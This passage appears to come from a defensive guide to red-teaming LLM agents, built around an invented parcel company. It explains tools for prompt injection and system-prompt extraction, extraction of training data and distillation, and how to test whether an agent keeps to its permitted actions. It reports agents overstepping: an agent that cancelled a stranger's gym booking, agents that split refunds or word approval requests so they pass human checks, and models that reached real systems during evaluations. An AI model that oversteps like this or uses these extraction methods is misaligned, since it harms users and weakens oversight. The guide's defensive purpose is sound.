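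A lenient judge does more damage in a loop than in a single test, because the generator learns to exploit its mistakes. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, one attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which did not show a real weakness. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

Dheekonda and colleagues describe the three best-known open-source tools:

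- PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI red team, is a kit for programmers who want to build their own attacks, including ones that unfold over several messages or use images and audio. It has converters that change a message's form, for instance by translating it, and a choice of judges.
- garak, from NVIDIA, is a scanner. It runs dozens of ready-made kinds of test for security flaws, bias, invented facts and prompt injection, and reports which ones the model failed.
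- promptfoo works from a configuration file that lists the target and the tests, so a team can easily run the same tests again.

Fernway could use garak for a first look at a new model and promptfoo to rerun old attacks after each update. The lamp seller's attack probably needs PyRIT or the team's own code, because someone has to program the steps that plant the text and check the mail. Dheekonda helped create PyRIT but now works for Dreadnode, which has a rival product.

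### Dreadnode's three-hour test

That rival product, Dreadnode's agent, uses a language model to control the tools. The operator describes a goal in ordinary English, and the agent chooses the attacks, writes the code, runs it and sorts the results. In a case study from May 2026, one operator gave it 68 goals, such as getting the target to write a phishing email or a biased job advertisement. The target was Llama Scout, a mid-size open model that Meta released in April 2025. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%.

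The 85% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of their results. Only 401 attacks (59.5%) got the model to comply fully, while 20 got partial compliance and 253 ended in a refusal. The 85% matches the 573 results that the system recorded as findings of any severity, including 152 of low severity. Full and partial successes total only 421, so the 152 low-severity findings appear to be responses that the system also classed as refusals. Each attack consisted of about 11 tries on average, so neither percentage is the chance that a single message works. The same language model wrote the attacks and judged the answers.

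Llama Scout was also an easy target. Even when the agent didn't disguise the request with a false persona, a translation or an encoding, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time by the same generous count. The result is therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. It is even weaker evidence about assistants like Fernway's, because every goal was to produce harmful or biased text, and the agent had no refund function to misuse or customer records to steal.

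Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that nobody had formally compared the agent with expert testers. The agent also sometimes refuses to run a legitimate test because its underlying model mistakes the test for a harmful request. A tester who doesn't notice the refusal could record an untested topic as safe.

The case study shows that one person can run hundreds of attacks in an afternoon without writing code. The agent rated 232 of the results critical, and somebody then has to work out which matter.

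### What people still do better

In 2025 it was unclear whether people or programs wrote better attacks. People collectively did better in Nasr and colleagues' 29 scenarios. But Dreadnode's researchers had analysed 214,271 attempts at 30 hacking challenges and found that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

GPT-Red has since shifted the evidence in favour of programs, at least for prompt injection. OpenAI trained it against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it at the same time. Wallace and colleagues then tested it on Arena scenarios it had not trained on, with GPT-5.1 as the target, and it succeeded far more often than the human participants had. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because GPT-Red could try out drafts on the target before submitting one, and the human figure is an average over all participants. But OpenAI's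 general-purpose GPT-5.5 roughly matched that average with a single attack and no practice. A good program is now probably a better choice than a person for rewriting a message until it achieves a set goal through a set channel.

People still chose GPT-Red's goals and the channels it attacked through. In training, it received a goal and a particular file or tool result to alter. In one test, it attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that took orders over chat. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order something worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. The researchers had picked those three harms, described the system and supplied a simulation to practise in. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.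 They also say it has had less training on images and on attacks that take several messages.

Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still outperform Dreadnode's agent at long-range reasoning, context-dependent deception and combining exploits in new ways, and on systems that few people have attacked before. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but he has a commercial reason to say the opposite. Models have improved since May, so the list may already be shorter.

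Competitions remain useful for similar reasons. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends them particularly for models that already resist known attacks, since fixed tests reveal few further weaknesses in those models. CAISI also plans to use the participants' attacks to improve its own tests.

The refund test at Fernway shows the kind of judgement that is hardest to automate. After the code rejected every refund call, an automated tool might have rewritten the email another 800 times. The tester instead asked who can create a damage report, a question they would not have found in any list of injection attacks.

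## Testing for extraction of prompts, secrets, training data and models

Extraction means getting a system to reveal information it should withhold. Attackers may want the system prompt, passwords, other people's conversations, text from the model's training or the model's abilities. For example, a fraudster could ask the assistant for its instructions and, if it reveals them, might notice that refunds depend on damage reports.

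| What the attacker takes | Who suffers | Who can fix it | Would Fernway's tester cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Fernway, if the prompt helps a fraudster or competitor | Fernway | Yes |
| Password or key in the context | Fernway, and anyone whose data it unlocks | Fernway | Yes |
| Another customer's conversation | That customer | Fernway, or the supplier of its chat software | Yes |
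| Memorised training text | The text's owner, or people it describes | The model's developer | Only if Fernway has trained the model further |
| The model's abilities | The model's developer | The model's developer | Rarely |

The tester first needs to know what each kind of user is allowed to see. If Fernway publishes the $50 limit on its website, the assistant leaks nothing by mentioning it, and Reyes is always allowed to ask for her own address. If the search fetches a document she isn't allowed to read, the fault is unauthorized retrieval, which needs a different fix. Copying a model's abilities fits the definition least well, because the attacker may be entitled to each answer. The developer objects to someone collecting millions of answers to train a rival model.

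### A false system prompt

Suppose a tester posing as a customer asks the assistant for its instructions and gets a page of rules in reply. According to the page, the assistant must be polite, protect customers' privacy and get a manager's approval for refunds above $100. A bounty hunter might well report this as a leak.

The tester has the real system prompt, which sets the limit at $50 and doesn't mention managers. The rules about politeness and privacy are roughly right, but the model could have produced them without copying the prompt, because it generates likely text and instructions for a support assistant are likely to look like this. Nothing in the output shows that any of it came from the prompt, so the tester shouldn't record a leak.

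A canary gives much better evidence. The tester adds the marker HERON-73 to the system prompt in the private copy of the assistant, and nowhere else. If the marker appears in a reply, the assistant has revealed at least part of its prompt. The assistant may also leak instructions without revealing the marker, because models often paraphrase their instructions and would probably drop a meaningless code. The tester can also add an odd rule, such as a 17-day deadline for claims on accordions. An assistant that mentions this deadline when asked about its instructions has leaked the rule, whatever words it uses. The $50 limit would make a poor canary because a model could easily guess a round number.

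The tester can then change the deadline to 23 days and ask again. If the answer changes to match, it came from the prompt.

A bounty hunter can't edit the prompt, so they usually have to check whether independent sessions agree. In ten new conversations, Fernway's assistant might mention politeness every time but give the refund limit as $100 in some, $75 in others, and leave it out of the rest. Details that vary like this are probably invented, and consistent ones are more credible, although a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

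### How well prompt extraction works

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used agreement to judge leaks from 41 commercial models. They built an AI agent that chooses among 28 techniques for obtaining a system prompt, half of them single messages and half longer conversations. It favours techniques that have worked on the current target, but also tries ones it has seldom used. With up to 20 attempts per model, it succeeded against all 41.

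An extraction counted as a "success" if repeated answers scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for similarity to one another. The researchers classified only one model, xAI's Grok, as giving the actual text of its prompt. For 68% of the models, the agent recovered only a basic identity and generic guidelines, much like the false page at Fernway. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one. The researchers reached the models through a service for programmers, so some models may have had no operator's system prompt to reveal.

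Some of the leaks were clearly real. The system prompt that the agent extracted from Grok scored 0.89 for similarity to the one xAI has published. The prompt it extracted from a helper agent inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, scored 0.94 against text that other people had recovered from the program's downloadable files. In tests with known prompts, answers that agreed more closely also tended to be more accurate. Agreement is therefore useful evidence when there is a prompt to find, but the 100% success rate is not evidence that the agent extracted a real prompt from all 41 models.

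A tester who has the real prompt still needs a sensible way to compare it with the leaked version. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to open a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. On a common measure of word overlap, a version telling the agent to refuse scored 84 out of 100, while a version with the right meaning but different words and layout scored 27.

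Li and colleagues prefer to compare whole prompts by meaning and to count how many of the original's key terms the attacker recovered. These measures can also mislead. In one of their examples, an older attack on a stock-control bot produced only a nearly blank stock report, in which the bot said it lacked the requested information. The report scored 83 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, probably because the system prompt contained the same report format. The researchers' own attack recovered every key term in that prompt, but its version also listed duties that the real prompt didn't contain, such as considering supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. A tester should therefore count invented rules as well as recovered ones.

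One prompt-extraction attack starts from a template of what system prompts usually contain, such as a role, a list of functions and an output format. It asks about each part in turn and uses the answers to shape later questions. On 150 prompts given to GPT-4o, it recovered 31% of the key terms on average, compared with 20% for the best older method.

Long, structured prompts were harder to extract, as were prompts behind software that shows users only the final answer. Li and colleagues also attacked six agents that operate a computer or phone screen. An attacker can see what these agents do but not the model's full output. Five older methods, each tried on all six agents, recovered no key terms in 24 of the 30 tests, while the new method recovered between 4% and 77% of the key terms. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results are better evidence of what makes extraction difficult than of how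 often it would work today. Fernway's assistant replies in full sentences, which give an attacker more information than an agent's clicks.

### Whether a leaked prompt is a vulnerability

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for LLM applications, argues that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control, so the leak itself isn't the real risk. On this view, the real fault is storing a password in the prompt or relying on the model to enforce rules about who may see which records. Attackers can also work out many of the instructions without a leak, by using the assistant and seeing what it refuses to do.

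OWASP's examples don't always make this distinction clear. In one, a bank's chatbot reveals that customers are limited to $5,000 of transactions a day, and attackers use this information to exceed the limit. That would be possible only if the bank's code didn't enforce the limit.

A leaked prompt can be treated as a vulnerability because it helps attackers. Zheng and colleagues describe extraction as reconnaissance, because a prompt can reveal which tools an assistant has and when it makes exceptions to its safety rules. Li and colleagues add that a competitor could use a stolen prompt to copy the service. In their prompt injection test, attempts to make a chatbot print a set phrase succeeded 13% of the time without the extracted prompt and 77% of the time with it.

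That comparison probably overstates the value of the leak, because the two attacks also differed in wording. The least successful extraction method recovered less than 1% of the key terms, yet attacks using its output still succeeded 41% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the new wording. A fairer test would also have used the new wording with an invented prompt.

A flaw in Open WebUI, a program that gives an organisation's users a chat interface to language models, is a stronger example. According to OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), the program sent every user's browser a list of available models that included the system prompts administrators had written. Anyone who looked at the web traffic could read the prompts without having to persuade a model to reveal them. The advisory rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10 for severity, and the developers fixed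 it in version 0.8.9. The advisory also cites OWASP's entry in support, although that entry plays down disclosure of the prompt itself.

The two positions can be reconciled. Open WebUI had data that only administrators were supposed to see, and ordinary code could have kept it from everyone else. When a model repeats its instructions, no such control has failed, because the model needs the prompt as input and could always repeat it. OWASP's view therefore seems right for most leaks through conversation. Fernway should write its system prompt as if customers will read it. The tester should still report a leak, but the prompt's contents matter most. A fraudster gains little from learning the $50 limit if the refund function enforces it. But if the prompt reveals that the assistant files a damage report whenever a customer complains, the fraudster has learned how to get a refund, and Fernway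 has to fix how it checks damage.

Many developers tell the model not to reveal its prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that this instruction reduced the similarity between extracted and real prompts by only 6% on average across four leading models, and slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.5. A longer warning that described the attack techniques reduced similarity by 18%. Li and colleagues tested a similar short instruction on GPT-4o. Similarity fell only from 81 to 73 out of 100 for their best attack, but the share of key terms recovered fell from 50% to 15%. The instruction may protect specific details even when the attacker gets the general idea. It is easy to add, but Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* sensibly advises developers to assume that everything in the prompt is public.

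### Passwords and other customers' conversations

The quickest way to find a password in Fernway's system prompt is to read the prompt. The tester should also read the tool descriptions and a sample of tool results. A real password in any of them is a finding even if no attack has extracted it yet, because a later one might. Fernway should move the password into the code that calls the payment company, where the model never sees it, and then change it in case someone has already copied it.

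To find out whether the assistant would reveal such a secret, the tester plants a fake key in the private copy and tries to extract it. Models can invent convincing keys, and planting a known one helps the tester tell a real leak from an invention. If the assistant produces a different key, the tester shouldn't try it on a live system. Fernway's security staff can check it against their records instead.

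A cross-session leak occurs when one person's conversation appears in another's. The likely cause is the surrounding software, because a model doesn't normally retain one customer's messages when answering the next. The software could put the wrong customer's messages in the model's context if it mixes up two accounts or stores everyone's notes in a shared memory. Promptfoo includes a test for this kind of leak.

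At Fernway, the test needs two invented customers:

1. The second customer asks the assistant about recent complaints, to show what it says before there is anything to leak.
2. The first customer reports a broken lamp and mentions the code HERON-88.
3. The second customer asks the same question again in a new conversation.
4. The tester searches both the reply and everything the model read for the code.
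5. The tester repeats the test with many conversations running at once, since some software confuses users only when it is busy.

If the code is in the second customer's context but not in the reply, the software has still mixed up the two conversations, and a tester who read only the replies would miss the fault. The log also shows how the code got into the context. If the ticket search fetched it, the tester should check the search permissions instead of the session handling.

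Suppose instead that the assistant gives the second customer a plausible street address that belongs to neither of the invented customers. If the address isn't in the context, the assistant may have made it up, or it may have memorised it in training, which is harder to check.

### Memorised training text

A model can memorise some passages during training and later reproduce them word for word. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), earlier estimates of how much training text models memorise range from 0.1% to 10% of sequences. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) credits Carlini and colleagues with first demonstrating, in 2021, that LLMs reproduce training text verbatim. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts that early attackers recovered hundreds of passages, some rare or sensitive.

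In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to act as a conversational assistant rather than simply continue text. A repetitive request made it stop behaving like a chatbot and print the data, including one verbatim string of slightly over 4,000 characters. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers searched for the output in a large collection of text that the company had probably used. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 38 words.

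The minimum length matters because a good model can guess short phrases. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had seen in training and 5,000 similar ones written after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether it reproduced the text that followed exactly. It matched the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the passages it had seen and about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so nearly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, on text the model had probably seen elsewhere.

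Some prompting methods also make memorisation look more common than it is. An earlier method searched for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and it succeeded with a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues used the same method to make Llama 2 produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's release. Llama 2 can't have memorised that remark, so producing a sentence this way doesn't show that a model memorised it.

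Researchers have since extracted much longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and two colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it refused, they sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. They then kept asking for more, without supplying more of the book's text. The table shows their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

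| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book extracted | Cost of asking for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

These are selected successes, and most attempts across all the books recovered 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues also used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes refused a request and later accepted the same one, so it may have memorised more. The evidence that the extracted text came from memory is strong. The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, and none of the models could continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training had ended. All four models are now old, and these results don't show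 whether current ones leak as much.

Match length is also central to a dispute about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study that gave models extra training on some books and then tested their recall of others. The extra training raised the measured share of a book that a model could reproduce by a factor of 2.5 to more than 15, with the highest scores at 85% to 90%. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that the study counted matches of only five words, collected from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, from which a model could rebuild short phrases. The study did not run the same test on books published after the models' training.

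Cooper has helped develop competing measures, but the objection is persuasive. In 24 of its 243 results, the study reported that a model had memorised 20% to 51% of a book, even though the model produced no matching passage longer than 20 words. The study also found some much longer passages, up to around 460 words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction.

An attacker may be unable to extract text that a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but the model was likely to reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. They propose calling a text extractable only if an attacker could get it with a realistic number of attempts.

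Fernway's tester would normally leave all this to the model's developer, since Fernway can't remove *Harry Potter* from a model it rents. But if Fernway trains the model further on old tickets, the model may memorise customers' addresses. To test for this, the tester could write 200 invented tickets, each with a random eight-digit code, and add only half of them to the training data. After training, the tester gives the model the start of each ticket and asks for the code. If the model completes codes from the tickets it was trained on but not from the others, it has memorised them. An eight-digit code is much shorter than 50 tokens, but the model has only a one in 100 million chance of guessing it, whereas it can often guess the end of an ordinary sentence. If the model fails this test, Fernway should remove personal details from the tickets and train the model again.

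### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can do it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts made over 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 per account, so individually many of them may not have looked unusual.

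According to Anthropic, MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges and mainly sought Claude's coding and tool-use skills. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct the reasoning Claude produces before it answers.

Anthropic has since added countermeasures against distillation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, sends a less capable model some requests related to distillation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* describes stronger protections in Fable 5.2, released in November. Anthropic says these techniques cut the amount of data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. It also prevents users from editing Claude's earlier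 context to extract its reasoning. A 90% cut to the campaigns from February would still have left the distillers with 1.6 million exchanges.

The law may give developers little protection against extraction. LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that trade secret law protects only information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. A developer would have a better case against someone who used thousands of coordinated accounts to learn more than a normal customer could.

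Fernway's assistant could give a distiller free access to the model behind it. The tester can check this by emailing the assistant a programming problem unrelated to parcels. If it replies with a full solution, and nothing limits the number of emails from one account, a stranger could collect thousands of answers at Fernway's expense. The tester can't measure how well Anthropic or any other developer detects distillation.

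## Testing whether an agent stays within its permitted actions

Extraction tests check what the assistant reveals. Fernway's assistant also pays refunds and sends email, so the tester has to check what it does. To do that, the tester needs a definition of the actions the assistant may take.

An agent may take an action if the user has a right to it, the task calls for it, and the operator's policy allows it. The action boundary separates actions that meet all three conditions from those that don't.

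An action can fail just one of these conditions. Suppose Ana Reyes asks for a refund on her neighbour's broken vase. She has requested it and Fernway refunds broken vases, but the money isn't hers. If she asks for a replacement for her own broken lamp and the assistant issues a refund instead, she could have had the refund but didn't ask for it. If she asks for an $80 refund on a broken mirror, she owns the parcel and the request is clear, but Fernway lets the assistant refund only up to $50 without an employee's approval.

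The task condition takes the most judgement. Handling a refund request requires some steps the customer never mentions, such as looking up the parcel record, but not every step that might help. The tester should write down the expected actions before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that whatever the assistant did was reasonable.

A violation occurs when the system carries out an action outside the boundary. If the assistant calls the refund function and the code rejects the call, the tester records a blocked attempt instead. The tester counts the two separately because a combined total would make a well-protected assistant look as bad as an unprotected one. Violations show what harm the whole system allows, and blocked attempts show how much its safety depends on the code.

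### Excessive agency and the confused deputy

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a closely related weakness, in which a model's faulty output can lead to damaging actions, whatever made the output faulty. OWASP traces this weakness to unnecessary functions, unnecessary permissions, or too much freedom to act without a person's approval. In one of its examples, an assistant only needs to read a user's email to summarise it, but its mail tool can also send messages.

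An agent can have excessive agency before it commits any violation. If Fernway's email function could also delete mail, the company should remove that ability even if 500 attacks have failed to trigger it. The tester can find this kind of fault by reading the code.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list of risks to third in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) based the new ranking on thousands of real incidents and expert opinion.

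A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for them. Reyes can't order Fernway's payment company to send her money, but the assistant can, because the refund function identifies itself with Fernway's key. If a fraudster persuades the assistant to pay for someone else's vase, the payment company receives a valid request from Fernway and has no reason to refuse it.

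The usual remedy is to make the deputy act with the user's rights instead of its own. OWASP recommends that other systems carry out each action in the context of the specific user, with the fewest privileges necessary. If the refund function could access only parcels on Reyes's account during her conversation, a request about the neighbour's vase would fail however persuasive it was. But this remedy doesn't prevent every violation. Without being tricked, an assistant could refund Reyes's lamp when she wanted a replacement, and the refund would still be within her rights.

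### Finding the cause

A forbidden refund can have three causes. An outsider may have planted an instruction in something the agent read, including notes it keeps between conversations. The user may have asked for a refund the agent isn't permitted to give. Or the agent may have issued the refund without being told to, because doing so helped it finish the task.

To find the cause, the tester reruns the conversation, changing one thing at a time. The tester removes the planted text to see whether it mattered, then restores it and replaces the user's demand with a modest request to see whether the user's pressure mattered. If the agent still issues the refund with both changes made, it is overstepping unprompted. Each version needs perhaps 20 runs.

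The cause affects what Fernway should do besides blocking the refund. If the assistant followed a planted instruction, Fernway can reduce the outside text it reads. If the assistant overstepped unprompted, Fernway may need a different model or a clearer instruction about when to stop. A check in the refund function can stop the payment in all three cases, so it is usually the first fix.

### The gym booking

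In August 2026, Australian media reported that an AI agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes the broadcaster ABC's account. A man named Andrew had asked an agent called OpenClaw to book gym classes, and it found a way to reserve places weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had tested the cancellation function on the person in first place. The booking system hadn't checked whose reservation the agent was cancelling.

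ZwillGen, a law firm that also tests AI agents, presents this as an agent choosing a forbidden method for a permitted goal. Its account leaves out Andrew's question about the waiting list, which Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) includes. He was not entitled to jump the queue, so he was asking for too much. The agent also overstepped, because Andrew had asked only whether the move was possible and never suggested cancelling anyone's place.

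The cancellation was a violation whichever cause was more important, because Andrew had no right to cancel another member's place. The gym's software lacked a check that would have blocked the request, but that didn't make the cancellation permitted. The operator's policy is harder to identify here than at Fernway, because Andrew ran the agent and the gym ran the booking system. An agent should respect the policies of whoever owns the system it acts on, as a human assistant would.

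The agent described the cancellation as a test, but the stranger really lost the place. According to ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, the agent couldn't reverse the cancellation. A red teamer's test environment should allow every action to be undone.

### Split refunds

Suppose Reyes wants $80 for her broken mirror and the assistant pays her $50 and then $30. Each payment is for her own damaged parcel, serves her request and is within the limit. A tester who judged each call separately would find nothing wrong, even though Fernway has paid $80 without an employee's approval.

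The tester therefore has to check the running total against the limit. The first $50 payment is permitted, but the second is a violation because it takes the total past the limit. ZwillGen has seen agents get past human approval in a similar way, by splitting a serious action into steps that each look ordinary.

If three of Reyes's parcels arrive broken and she claims $40 for each, the total is $120, but these are separate losses and Fernway might be willing to pay them all. Whether the agent may do so depends on whether the $50 limit applies to each payment, parcel or customer, and over what period. Fernway may never have decided this, in which case the tester should ask before scoring the result.

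### Approval requests that leave something out

Fernway requires an employee to approve larger refunds. Suppose the assistant asks, "May I refund $80 to Ana Reyes for a broken mirror?" The employee agrees, without knowing that Fernway has already sent Reyes a new mirror. The employee approved a refund for an ordinary loss, so the approval doesn't cover this payment, and the tester should count the refund as a violation. If the request had mentioned the new mirror and the employee had still approved it, the decision might be foolish, but the assistant would have stayed within its permitted actions.

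Human approval is often a weaker control than it appears. ZwillGen reports that agents sometimes describe an action too narrowly when they ask for permission. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a short summary always leaves something out.

Fernway can reduce this risk by having ordinary code write the approval request. The code would take the amount, the recipient and any earlier refunds or replacements directly from the company's records, and the employee would see the model's explanation separately. The code must also run exactly the call that the employee approved, so that the model can't change the amount afterwards.

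The agreement with Fernway forbids deceiving its staff, so a tester plays the employee who approves the agent's requests. The tester compares each approval request with the tool call that follows it and notes anything the request left out that would have changed the decision. This test doesn't show how carefully a real employee reads the hundredth request of the day, which Fernway would have to study separately.

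### Mapping tools and credentials

The tester starts with the list of functions from the scoping stage and adds the credential each function uses, such as a password or key, along with everything that credential can do. For example, a refund function may use a key that can also change Fernway's bank details. ZwillGen often finds keys available to tools that don't need them.

Checking each of an agent's functions is more practical than checking every path to them. Lynch and Harang rank agents by how predictable their paths are. At the lowest level, an agent makes a fixed chain of calls. At the highest, it can loop back and try again, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. Fernway's assistant can loop, so nobody could test every conversation that might end in a refund. But it has only a few functions, and a single one handles all refunds.

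Promptfoo recommends treating every function available to the agent as if it were public. At Fernway, the tester would imagine that customers could call the refund function themselves with any parcel number and amount. A customer who could steal money that way might also be able to steal it by persuading the assistant to call the function.

### The permission table

The tester then writes a permission table, which applies the three conditions to each action that matters. The example below covers one task, in which Reyes reports that her $38 lamp arrived broken and asks for her money back. She has also asked Fernway to replace a chipped mug.

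| Action | Does Reyes have a right to it? | Does the task call for it? | Does Fernway's policy allow it? | Does code outside the model stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $38 for the lamp | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, correctly |
| Refund the lamp a second time | No | No | No | No, because the function checks each amount but not the total |
| Pay Reyes for a neighbour's broken vase | No | No | No | No, because the function checks for damage but not ownership |
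| Refund the chipped mug | Yes | No | Yes | No, because the function can't tell what she asked for |
| Email Reyes about her refund | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, correctly |
| Email a copy to the lamp's seller | Yes, if she asks | No | No | Yes, the function sends only to the address on her account |
| Email Reyes the neighbour's address | No | No | No | No, because the function checks the recipient but not the text |

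To fill in the last column, the tester calls each function directly from a script, using the arguments the assistant would supply. This takes a few minutes, and the result doesn't depend on how the model happens to respond. If the function pays for the neighbour's vase, only the model's refusal can prevent a fraudulent payment. The tester should report this even if the assistant refuses every such request during the test.

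The gaps in the invented results differ in how hard they are to fix. Fernway can easily add the missing checks on totals and ownership, since its records contain the necessary facts. The mug is harder because the right action depends on what Reyes meant in an email, which ordinary code can't interpret reliably. The neighbour's address is between the two in difficulty. A filter could look for addresses that don't belong to Reyes, but it would miss one that the assistant described in other words.

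### Building a test environment

Everything the assistant does in the test should be reversible. The agreement already excludes real money and outside addresses from the test, so Fernway only needs to add a script that resets the invented parcels after each run.

The tester also has to verify that the environment is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security evaluations. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the evaluation partner had misconfigured it, leaving it online. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later search of roughly 481 million found no others as serious.

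Before the first attack, Fernway's tester should therefore try to reach an outside website and email an outside address that the tester owns. Both attempts should fail. Telling the agent in the system prompt that it is in a simulation does not block its access to outside systems.

### Setting a goal and blocking the obvious route

ZwillGen gives the agent only a goal, blocks part of the expected route, and watches what it does. This shows how the agent acts on its own, whereas dictating every step would show whether it obeys forbidden instructions. The agent may ask for help, stop at the limit of its authority, or treat that limit as another technical problem to solve.

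At Fernway, a tester plays Reyes and asks politely for $80 for the broken mirror. The refund function rejects anything over $50, and the approval function returns a message that no employee is available until Monday. The agent should tell Reyes that she will have to wait.

In an invented set of 40 runs, the assistant does this 31 times. In six runs it pays $50 and then $30, which the tester records as a violation. In the other three it repeats the $80 call with a more urgent explanation. The function rejects it each time, and the tester records these runs as blocked attempts. No attacker took part, and Reyes was willing to wait and asked for nothing improper, so the assistant overstepped unprompted.

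Fernway changes the refund function to add up all payments for a parcel. In 40 more runs there are no violations, but the assistant still tries to split the refund five times. The fix protects the money but doesn't change the model's behaviour. Those five attempts belong in the report because the assistant may try to get around another limit in a similar way, and Fernway may not have a check there.

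### Recording every call

An agent's final message is poor evidence of what the agent did. The agent may apologise for being unable to pay after it has already paid, or announce a refund that never went through. Promptfoo therefore lets the judge see a summary of the agent's tool calls along with its reply. A call containing another customer's account number, for example, is strong evidence that the agent tried to reach someone else's data.

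The tool can also give this summary to the program that writes the attacks, including which of the target's defences stopped the last attempt. This makes the attacker stronger but less realistic, since Fernway's customers can't see the log. Promptfoo suggests withholding the summary from the attacking program on the first pass.

Once the tester has found a violation, Fernway can add a permanent test for it. Promptfoo's documentation describes a very similar case, in which a support agent issues a refund without confirming who owns the account. The developers add a small test that fails if the agent makes that call again. At Fernway, it would be useful to check whether the payment went through as well as whether the agent made the call, because the two problems can need different fixes.

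### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, reports the results of the largest public test up to that time of whether agents stay within their permitted actions. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. They made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 policy violations, and every model failed repeatedly.

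The competition had 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the participant had to obtain another patient's information. In another, a sales agent had to price insulin at or below a legal limit of $35 a vial, and the participant had to get it to sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts from the British and American government institutes reviewed appeals when necessary.

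The table shows the average share of user sessions in which direct and indirect attacks succeeded.

| Kind of violation | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Pursuing a forbidden objective | 7.0% | No figure | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All kinds | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

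These rates are higher than the roughly 3.4% of attempts that succeeded (62,000 out of 1.8 million), probably because participants often made several attempts in a session. The prohibited-content row is less relevant to whether an agent stays within its permitted actions, since an agent can write a scam without using any tool.

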